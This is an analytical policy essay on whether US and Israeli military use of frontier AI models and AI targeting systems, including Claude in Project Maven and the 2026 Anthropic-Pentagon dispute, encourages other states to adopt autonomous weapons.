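# Does democratic military use of frontier AI models lead other countries to adopt autonomous weapons?

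## The claim, its opponents and the terms

Militaries have used software to find and track targets for decades, but their use of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, is much newer. According to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, the US military reportedly used one such model, Anthropic's Claude, in its attack on Venezuela and soon afterwards in the war with Iran. Critics fear that when a democracy uses frontier models in war, other governments will find it easier to adopt autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Opponents of this claim reply that Russia, China and others are building such weapons for reasons of their own, and that restraint by democracies would mostly change who gets them first.

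The disagreement is over whether other states would have adopted autonomous weapons later, or less, if democracies had held back. The order of events cannot settle this. If one state fields a weapon two years after another, it may be emulating the first, meaning that it adopted the weapon, or adopted it sooner, because the first state did. But cheaper chips and a nearby war may instead have pushed both states to adopt it, without either copying the other. A five-year delay could matter a good deal even if every state ended up with the same arsenal, because it would give diplomats, who have been discussing limits on these weapons since 2014, more time to agree on them.

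### The two positions

The critics' case goes back at least to 2015, when thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with technological risks. The signatories warned that a global arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons.

Democratic military use could encourage other countries to adopt autonomous weapons in several ways. The first country to use a weapon finds out whether it works and how much protest it brings, and others can learn from its experience. Because democracies claim to fight by the rules, a government criticized for using such weapons later can also cite their example as an excuse. Access to the models may matter too. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a Harvard study group, argues that general-purpose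 models have lowered the entry barrier for states with smaller economies. These states cannot afford to train their own models, but they can license one now that companies including Google, Meta and OpenAI have dropped their early bans on military use. This gives the critics only some support, because commercial models would have become cheaper and better without any military customer, and the same paper points to open-source models that armed groups can obtain without anyone's license.

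Some critics of the Pentagon raise objections that don't depend on other countries copying the United States. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warns that fully autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision to kill makes it easier for a country to go to war (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

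On the other side, the US government is the most prominent holder of the view that rivals will adopt autonomous weapons anyway. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump wrote that competitors had kept deploying autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" while American bureaucracy slowed adoption at home. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande make the fuller argument in *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They argue that Russia is learning from every engagement in Ukraine, and that the United States cannot learn as fast if it only deliberates. On their account, Russia's reasons for adopting autonomy come from the battlefield and don't depend on what Washington permits itself. Jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and drone,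 each strike ties up several people, and software fixes both problems.

Their evidence is weaker than their conclusion. They write in one passage that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest, with a model called the V2U, but in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The weaker claim still supports their side, but it describes a country that is moving toward adoption and could in principle still speed up or slow down.

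Better support comes from a critic of US policy, the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic. In 2023 its *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* listed ten states investing heavily in AI and related technologies to develop autonomous weapons systems: the United States, Australia, China, India, Iran, Israel, South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United Kingdom. The list predates the Venezuela and Iran operations by about three years, so those operations cannot have started the programs, though they could have sped them up.

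It is harder to tell how far China has adopted military AI. Two researchers, Verdi and Khlaaf, told Euronews in *AI on the battlefield* (2026) that no public information showed China integrating AI into its military in any way. Mishra and colleagues write that China has rapidly brought AI into strategic planning and training, and cite a university team that used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate battle simulations. Simulations are far from weapons, so the two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. But if Chinese leaders are cautious about losing control of the technology, as Verdi believes, an American example could still weaken their restraint.

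The "anyway" position is also awkward for anyone who thinks the United States has to respond to its rivals' weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for members of Congress, records the view that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that American policy must take account of what adversaries bring to the battlefield. Both claims treat one state's adoption as a cause of another's. Someone who accepts that about the United States needs a reason to reject it about China or Turkey. Such a reason may exist. Russia's war, for instance, could outweigh every other influence on its government. But the reason has to come from evidence about the particular state.

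So both sides could be partly right. Russia might have built these weapons on the same schedule whatever democracies did, while a mid-sized power that was not at war might have waited to see what other countries could do without being punished.

### Model, decision aid, weapon

Public argument tends to confuse frontier models, decision-support systems and autonomous weapons. A frontier model is a general-purpose tool. Claude, for example, can both draft emails and summarize intelligence reports. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or describes possible targets for people who then decide whether to strike. The analyst Steven Feldstein, speaking to The Jerusalem Post, described Israel's as a way to identify suspects "at a mass scale" from phone calls, text messages and location data. Such systems do not need a frontier model. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known effort,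 began in 2017 with image-recognition networks that could do little besides sort objects in surveillance footage.

The usual definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the definition, which covers weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, and is much wider than the phrase "killer robot" suggests. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, said the United States had worked with such systems "for decades" and named the Aegis destroyers and the Phalanx gun, which shoots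 down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react.

The worry is about other countries adopting weapons that search for people or vehicles in places where civilians may also be, not about them copying defensive systems like the Phalanx. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) makes roughly the same distinction. It requires approval for most new autonomous weapons from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. It exempts supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by firing at incoming objects, and not at people.

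Putting a frontier model into a decision-support system does not produce an autonomous weapon, because a person still has to choose the target and order the attack. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. In early 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the frontier models of the time "simply not reliable enough" for autonomous weapons, but added that such weapons might prove critical to national defense. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped update its directive on autonomous weapons, agreed in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that large language models are the wrong tool, and said the Pentagon had not been planning to use them this way.

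### One strike, from sensor to release

Imagine a strike on a truck-mounted rocket launcher, with equipment of the kind both armies use in Ukraine.

A surveillance drone films a tree line, and image-recognition software marks a shape as a probable launcher. A second program combines the video with satellite pictures and radio intercepts, adds the launcher to a list and ranks it above some parked trucks. An analyst could then ask a frontier model which units have moved through the area since morning, and the model would condense a few hundred reports into a paragraph. Marking the launcher, ranking it and summarizing the reports are all decision support.

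Next, a commander looks at the image, checks what stands near the tree line and orders the strike. The commander is *in the loop* because nothing happens without the order. If the software instead assigns a drone and launches after thirty seconds unless the commander cancels, the commander is *on the loop*, because the attack goes ahead by default but a person can stop it. In a third case, the commander approves attacks on any launcher inside a ten-kilometer box and goes to bed, and overnight the software matches drones to launchers as they appear. People are *out of the loop* for each of those targets, although a person set the limits.

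Bondar and Mande count three to six people behind one strike by a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its camera. Each drone has its own pilot, supported by someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer for the payload and a commander who makes the decision. Suppose a person picks a launcher as the target, then a jammer cuts the pilot's link in the last few hundred meters and software on board keeps the drone aimed at it. Nobody can now intervene, but under American definitions the weapon is only semi-autonomous because a person picked the target. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, puts today's precision-guided weapons in that class. If the drone had instead searched the tree line and picked the launcher itself, it would have been an autonomous weapon, perhaps with identical hardware.

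"A human in the loop" therefore means little unless the stage at which the human is involved is specified. A defense official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. Horowitz had called that requirement a myth a year earlier, and the definition supports him, since it covers weapons that need no operator input after activation. The directive requires human judgment, which is a looser standard.

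The stages can also merge. Militaries call the whole sequence the kill chain, and Jones, a lecturer on war at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that AI has greatly shortened it. A commander who has thirty seconds per target is in a similar position to one who can only cancel strikes.

### The 2026 dispute over the definition

These distinctions became political in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or in "fully autonomous weapons". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the company be designated a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon signed with OpenAI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* that the dispute followed a debate about Golden Dome, a planned missile shield. Autonomy in weapons is oldest and least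 controversial in missile defense, so the two sides may have meant different kinds of weapons. Horowitz complained in ChinaTalk that nobody knows what "fully autonomous weapons" means.

On June 5 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. Bondar and Mande want the new version to cover software. They point out that the existing test depends on what the human does, not on what the machine is made of, so a program that chooses targets and commands drones to hit them should count as a weapon just as a drone does. That seems right, but they would also include any agent inside the military "whose actions can lead to a kill". A model that summarizes radio intercepts can lead to a kill without selecting or engaging a target, so a definition that includes it no longer separates systems that select and engage targets from those that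 don't.

In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Noah Tan (2026) opposed a large rewrite of the definitions. Members of Congress have instead proposed widening the rules without changing the definition. The current directive covers only weapons. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defense bill would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called a "big change".

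The 90 days ran out in early September, and no updated directive had appeared in public by early December. The Pentagon did not wait for one before setting a deadline for a new four-star command for autonomous warfare. A November 30 memo obtained by Vincent (2026), and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets October 1, 2027 as the date for the command to reach initial capability.

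What counts as a precedent depends on how "autonomous weapon" is defined. Under the existing definition, American use of Claude to help plan strikes is a precedent for decision support, and a critic still has to show how that leads another state to autonomous weapons. Under the widest reading of Bondar and Mande's proposal, the United States has already used an autonomous weapon with a frontier model inside it, so the critic no longer has to show that link, but only because the label has changed. The existing, narrower definition is better for tracing who copied whom.

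American wording has spread. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, a survey of states' definitions, traces the most common one to the 2012 directive, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) finds variations of it at the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. States have not agreed on an official definition. Borrowing a definition takes little effort, so the spread of this one is weak evidence that weapons would spread too.

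### Which states, and what counts as adopting

Political scientists usually rely on an index to classify states as democracies. The Polity project scores governments from −10 to +10, and researchers commonly treat 6 or more as a democracy. The Varieties of Democracy project, or V-Dem, sorts states into closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies and liberal democracies. The two can disagree about states that matter here, such as India, which Polity scored well above 6 in the 2010s but V-Dem has for years called an electoral autocracy.

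For frontier models, the harder problem is the small sample, since the United States is the only well-documented democratic user. It is also the world's strongest military power and largest arms exporter. If other governments follow it, they may do so because it is powerful or because they buy its products, rather than because it is a democracy.

"Adoption" can mean that a state possesses a weapon, has used it, or has written it into doctrine. Whether other countries would have adopted autonomous weapons anyway may depend on which meaning is used. Possession was widespread long ago under the Pentagon's broad definition. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that dozens of militaries already had some autonomous weapons, such as missile defenses. The list of those used against people or vehicles is short and contested, and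 Russia's V2U is a leading example. Doctrine can come before possession or use, since a government can write a policy or set up a command for weapons it does not yet have.

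## What democratic militaries have done with frontier models

The American military began using Claude in 2024. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes a federal appeals court's statement that the Pentagon had used the model "in connection with various military operations". The court did not name the operations. Most of what else is publicly known comes from journalists' anonymous sources or from documents made public when Anthropic sued the government.

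### Claude inside Maven

By 2024 Project Maven did much more than sort objects in surveillance footage. Its Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, puts satellite images, drone video and unit positions on one map. Staff can use it to pass a target from the analyst who finds it to the commander who approves it and then to the unit that fires. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University described in 2024 how roughly 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the work of a targeting staff of about 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Her account came out before Anthropic and Palantir announced their partnership, so Claude probably did not contribute to that gain.

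Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services formed a partnership in November 2024 to offer Claude to American defense and intelligence agencies through Palantir's platform. In this kind of arrangement, Palantir's software holds the data and sends language tasks to Claude. If an officer asks which air-defense units have moved this week, the software gathers the reports the officer is allowed to see and sends them to Claude with the question, and Claude drafts an answer. Maven's older image-recognition networks could label a truck but couldn't read informants' reports about it.

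Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the Pentagon's use of Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, from March 2025. Once Anthropic had delivered a model, it could not read the military's prompts, so it could see little of how the military used it. Anthropic also could not alter the model or shut it down. It could only train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before using.

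Anthropic's limits on military use were promises in a contract. By January 2026, the terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". Neither ban covers suggesting targets for a commander to approve.

### Venezuela and Iran

On January 3, 2026, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. The Wall Street Journal reported in February, citing unnamed sources, that the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir. The reports did not make clear what the model was used for. Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations told Euronews he supposed it had done "more mundane tasks" such as analyzing satellite images.

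The nearest thing to official confirmation is a complaint in a March 2 memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology "in our warfighting systems" while military operations were under way. He later explained that an Anthropic executive had made a remark to one of the Pentagon's software vendors. News reports identified the vendor as Palantir and the operation as the Maduro raid, though Lin's account of the record names neither. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. So a senior official has put in writing that Claude was part of American warfighting systems, but he did not say what it did there.

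The Iran campaign began on February 28, a day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. His order gave the Pentagon six months to phase the model out, so commanders could still use it. According to The Wall Street Journal, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. On March 4, The Washington Post cited unnamed sources who said that Maven, which had Claude built in, had suggested hundreds of targets during the planning, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

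Officials said much less. Central Command announced that its forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in March that they were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, but he did not name any model. He said humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot.

News coverage has often linked Claude to the 1,000 targets as if the model had produced the list. People may have considered the targets properly even at a thousand a day, or one every 86 seconds. Many officers work in parallel, and American planners had spent years listing Iranian bases and missile sites, so commanders may have approved a good part of the list well before the war. Judging how much control people had would require knowing how long they spent on each suggestion and how often they rejected one. The public accounts include neither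 number, even for the early strike that hit an Iranian girls' school.

Experts also disagree about whether Claude was useful. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Euronews that she and others questioned whether such flawed models could succeed in any military setting. Verdi thought both operations looked effective and that Washington might therefore drop more safeguards, including human oversight. Foreign officers could draw the same lesson. But the raid that captured Maduro might have worked just as well without Claude.

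### Anthropic's two limits

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon started in the fall of 2025, when the two discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial chatbots. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the words "any lawful use".

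Amodei gave his reasons in emails to Michael, which Lin summarized. He cited Claude's unreliability in autonomous warfare and also raised surveillance, writing that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". A promise to obey the law could not settle that worry, because he thought the law had gaps. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

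Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", the radio station WFMD reported. If the Pentagon and its supplier both meant what they said, they disagreed mainly about whether a supplier may forbid something that the government considers its own decision.

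Michael's best argument was about emergencies. He said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. A commander under missile attack can hardly wait for a company to answer the phone. Joel Thayer, a lawyer at a think tank close to the administration, made a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), citing the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses. Anthropic could not have switched Claude off in mid-battle, but an officer who takes contracts seriously might still hesitate to go beyond the limits.

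Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of doing so, and that the government had since backed away from the claim.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

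Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, Trump issued his order to the federal agencies, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours later (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

The published part of OpenAI's agreement lets the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This resembles Anthropic's limit, but it depends on rules, some of which the Pentagon can rewrite. If the Pentagon stopped requiring human control for some kind of weapon, OpenAI's limit would no longer cover that weapon, whereas Anthropic's still would have. OpenAI replied that it had other protections, since it would run the models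 only in the cloud and behind its own safeguards. In a memo to his staff that later leaked, Amodei called these protections "safety theater".

### The lawsuits and the contracts

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In San Francisco, Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on August 27. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it. Her evidence included an email about the contract that Michael sent Amodei on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, in which he wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government had also kept discussing how it might use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

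The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on September 25 under a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains, voting two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude. The majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

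On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its lawyers argued in the petition that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20 Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

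For now the Pentagon is allowed to keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them, but Lin's ruling stops it from ordering those contractors to drop Anthropic altogether. Another court win for Anthropic would not by itself bring Claude back, since even Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September the Pentagon expected to have all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October and had begun using frontier models tuned for the military. So ending the Claude contract would change the Pentagon's supplier but not its use of frontier models.

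### The orders of 2026 and the new command

Hegseth's "any lawful use" instruction was part of a broader AI strategy he signed on January 9. The strategy aimed to make the military "AI-first", and one passage was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". It launched seven flagship projects, including Agent Network, which was to build AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Hegseth also wanted soldiers to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he argued that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than using imperfect systems.

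In June, Trump then ordered the military and the national security agencies to speed up their adoption of AI (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

On September 30, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. It would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), at the same level as the headquarters that ran the Iran campaign. The team setting it up is called Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English archers with longbows beat a larger French army.

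The team's memo of November 30 sets three deadlines, which Vincent also reported. By December 4 the team was to send guidance to the forces and direct the services on careers in robotics. By December 31 it is to consult Congress about the command's powers to buy equipment, and by January 7, 2027, the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander. Congress must authorize a new combatant command. If it does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

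The command's name suggests more autonomy than its mission statement does. The statement refers to "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive equipment with cheap drones. None of this requires a weapon that picks its own targets, and remotely piloted drones could do most of it. Foreign planners may still conclude from the name that the United States is building an autonomous force, and may decide to build one too, whatever the command ends up buying.

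### Israel's target lists

Israel was using AI to generate targets on a large scale before anyone reported that Claude had been used in an American operation. Its best-known systems are the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants. Both are narrower programs that look for patterns in surveillance data, and neither appears to be a frontier model.

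The Israeli military has spoken openly about the Gospel, its targeting software. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the software had produced 100 a day during the 2021 war.

Most public information about Lavender comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. They told him that Lavender had scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and that it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the person was male. The officers used the system even though an internal check had found it wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

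The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Abraham's sources were anonymous, but six of them gave detailed and broadly consistent accounts. If those accounts are accurate, Lavender's output largely determined who was targeted, even though a person approved every strike.

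The Israeli military also used commercial models for this work. In February 2025 the Associated Press found that its use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI was nearly 200 times higher in March 2024 than in the week before the Hamas attack of October 2023. Intelligence staff used it to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, then checked the results against Israel's own targeting systems. This resembles Claude's reported use in Maven but comes earlier in the process, where a mistranslated word can still put someone on a target list.

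In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's Defense Ministry after The Guardian reported that the country's signals intelligence agency was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft could do this because the work ran on its own cloud, a kind of control that Anthropic never had over Claude Gov. But The Guardian reported that the agency had already moved the data off Microsoft's servers and planned to store it with Amazon.

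### What other governments could cite

AI-assisted targeting with human approval is the Israeli and American practice that other governments can most easily cite. Both countries have publicly defended it by saying that people make the final decision. Any government can make the same claim, even if its officers spend 20 seconds on each target, because outsiders rarely learn how long the review took. Israel set this example before the United States did, using its own software. If press reports are right, the United States showed that a general-purpose model from a commercial company could do part of the work.

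The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic matters most to other democracies. A government that already controls its AI companies learns little from it, but a British or Australian ministry that buys American models could now ask for "any lawful use" and cite the Pentagon as a precedent. It is less certain whether this leads to autonomous weapons, since the Pentagon denied that it wanted to use Claude in such weapons and OpenAI's terms still mention human control. But Hegseth showed that a government can punish a supplier for refusing and find a replacement the same day, so the next company may well ask for fewer restrictions.

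Open investment in autonomous forces is, of these acts, the most closely related to the weapons that critics fear, but it has the least to do with frontier models. The drones that Russia and Ukraine are making more autonomous use small programs that run on board, and the new command could buy thousands of similar drones without using a large language model. A country that built its own drone force in response would be following the United States, but it would have had the same reason to do so even if the Pentagon had never used Claude.

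## How one country's use of a weapon can lead others to adopt it

After one country uses a new weapon, another may adopt it because it has seen the weapon work, can now buy it more easily, expects less blame for using it, wants to look like a modern military power, or fears a rival that has it. Each reason leaves different evidence. For example, a purchase by a country with no enemies is poor evidence of fear but may be good evidence of status-seeking. Whether the early adopter is a democracy also matters more for some of these reasons than for others, and it matters little to a government that fears a rival.

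### Fear of a rival

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the classic account of how fear leads states to copy one another in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No world government protects states from one another, so each has to protect itself. When one finds a better way to fight, it threatens its rivals, which must copy it or fall behind.

If countries adopt a weapon out of fear, the early adopter's rivals should follow first, soon after they learn of the weapon, and their planning documents should name the country they are worried about. The case for fear would be weaker if unthreatened states adopted the weapon just as quickly, or if the supposed followers had started their programs before the threat existed.

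A country alarmed by another's new weapon doesn't always build the same one. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a 2010 book by Michael Horowitz, most countries have preferred to counter aircraft carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles rather than build carriers. Many states that could have built nuclear weapons relied on American ones instead. Similarly, a government alarmed by autonomous drones might respond by buying guns and nets to stop them rather than adopting its own.

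Governments may come to fear a rival's military AI on very little evidence. Satellites can show a rival building an aircraft carrier, but a Reaper drone flown by an algorithm would look the same from the outside as one flown by a pilot, as Horowitz (2018) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. He expects governments that cannot measure a rival's progress to assume the worst. A state could then respond to a weapon that its rival does not have or has not yet used, which makes it hard to test whether fear drove the response by comparing the dates when each country acted.

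### Proof that the weapon works

Other states can also watch what a weapon does in the early adopter's wars, and how the enemy learns to counter it, before they decide whether to adopt it.

A country may learn from another a new way to use equipment it already owns. Horowitz gives the example of mid-19th-century Europe, where every country had railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time. The Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to move and direct large forces quickly. Other armies then reorganized to do the same, a change that would not have shown up in a record of who bought railways.

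*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes smaller wars as testing grounds for military AI and states that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already share what they learn. It stresses practical knowledge, such as how to get around an enemy's countermeasures, which people mostly learn from others who have done it.

Demonstrating a weapon in combat should influence the user's allies and enemies alike, and states with observers near the fighting should learn the most. Public failures would provide the most telling evidence, because if other countries keep buying a weapon at the same rate after it fails, they were not buying it because of how it performed.

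### Supply, and who can make use of it

An early adopter can make a weapon easier for other countries to get, even if its example doesn't make them want it more. Its orders may pay for the factory that later exports the weapon, or its engineers may leave to start companies abroad. If this effect matters, adoption should jump after supply expands, such as when a new exporter enters the market, and later adopters' hardware should trace back to the early adopter or its suppliers. The effect looks weaker if the crucial parts come from civilian industry, because a part such as a camera chip designed for phones helps every drone maker regardless of which army used drones first.

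In Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, whether a state adopts a major military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much the military's organization has to change. The financial cost depends on the price of each unit and on whether businesses want the same technology, since commercial demand spreads it faster. Organizational change is hardest when the innovation disrupts what a military sees as its main task or threatens the people with the most prestige, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

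A weapon's financial cost and the reorganization it requires don't always go together. Nuclear weapons are very expensive but require relatively little reorganization. Suicide bombing costs little, but older groups with settled habits, such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, never adopted it, while al-Qaeda did. Carrier warfare is difficult both financially and organizationally. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master it and failed, and in 2018 Horowitz judged that China's navy was only starting to become competent at it after twenty years of work.

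Organizational capacity is difficult to measure. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians and security scholars, objected that Horowitz judged a terrorist group's flexibility by its age, and said its size would have been a better guide. Without an agreed measure, analysts may decide afterwards that any state that failed to adopt a weapon lacked the capacity to do so.

The theory predicts that AI decision-support systems will spread faster than forces built around autonomous weapons. Software that sorts drone footage, as Project Maven's did, threatens nobody's career, so it should spread easily. Swarms of cheap drones that replace crewed aircraft should meet much more resistance. The American military, for example, declined to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier autonomously. Cost should also help software spread, because running a finished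 model takes far less computing power than training an advanced one.

But the theory applies only "once states have the necessary exposure" to an innovation, according to Horowitz, quoted in Strategic Studies Quarterly. It predicts which states can follow, but not whether they needed another state to adopt the innovation first.

### Permission

Governments also consider what others will blame them for. If a respected state uses a weapon and faces few consequences, others may use the weapon openly or write it into doctrine. This is the route where it matters most that the early adopter is a democracy, because a government accused of brutality gains little by pointing out that Russia does the same.

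*The Proliferation of Drone Warfare*, in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, warned that American drone strikes lent legitimacy to similar killings by other states. But it also noted the writer Max Boot's view that other countries were unlikely to follow any American precedent.

The best-known theory of how standards of conduct spread between states comes from Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*. They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity, and describe three stages in how norms develop. In the first, campaigners try to persuade governments to accept the norm, as the Swiss banker Henry Dunant did for the protection of wounded soldiers after he saw the battle of Solferino in 1859. If enough states agree, the norm reaches a tipping point and "cascades", meaning that other governments adopt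 it because their peers have, and because they want to seem legitimate or be well thought of. In the third stage, the norm becomes so familiar that hardly anyone debates it.

Many norms never reach a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink write that this point rarely comes before a third of all states have accepted a norm, which today would mean about 64 members of the United Nations. For example, twenty states had given women the vote by 1930, after more than eighty years of campaigning, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years.

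It also matters which states accept the norm. A ban on a weapon needs support from at least some of the countries that make it. Britain and France produced land mines, and their decision in mid-1997 to support a ban may have helped prompt the rush of states to join the treaty that December. The ban spread even though the United States refused to join.

Finnemore and Sikkink were mostly explaining how restraints spread, whereas critics of democratic military AI worry that its use will make autonomous weapons seem permissible. There is no general ban on these weapons for an American example to weaken, so the example would have to work mainly by preventing one. The history of the land-mine treaty suggests that one country's refusal to join, even a superpower's, may not be enough to do that.

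How governments justify using a weapon can show whether they recognize a norm against it. The United States explained at length why it felt compelled to keep using land mines in South Korea, and Finnemore and Sikkink take this as a sign that it recognized the norm against them. By the same reasoning, the belief that a weapon is permissible is spreading when governments stop justifying its use, or justify it by pointing to another country. If one country's use spread that belief, later adopters should cite that country or borrow its legal wording, and they should include states that care about criticism. If all the later adopters already ignored criticism, permission probably made little difference to them.

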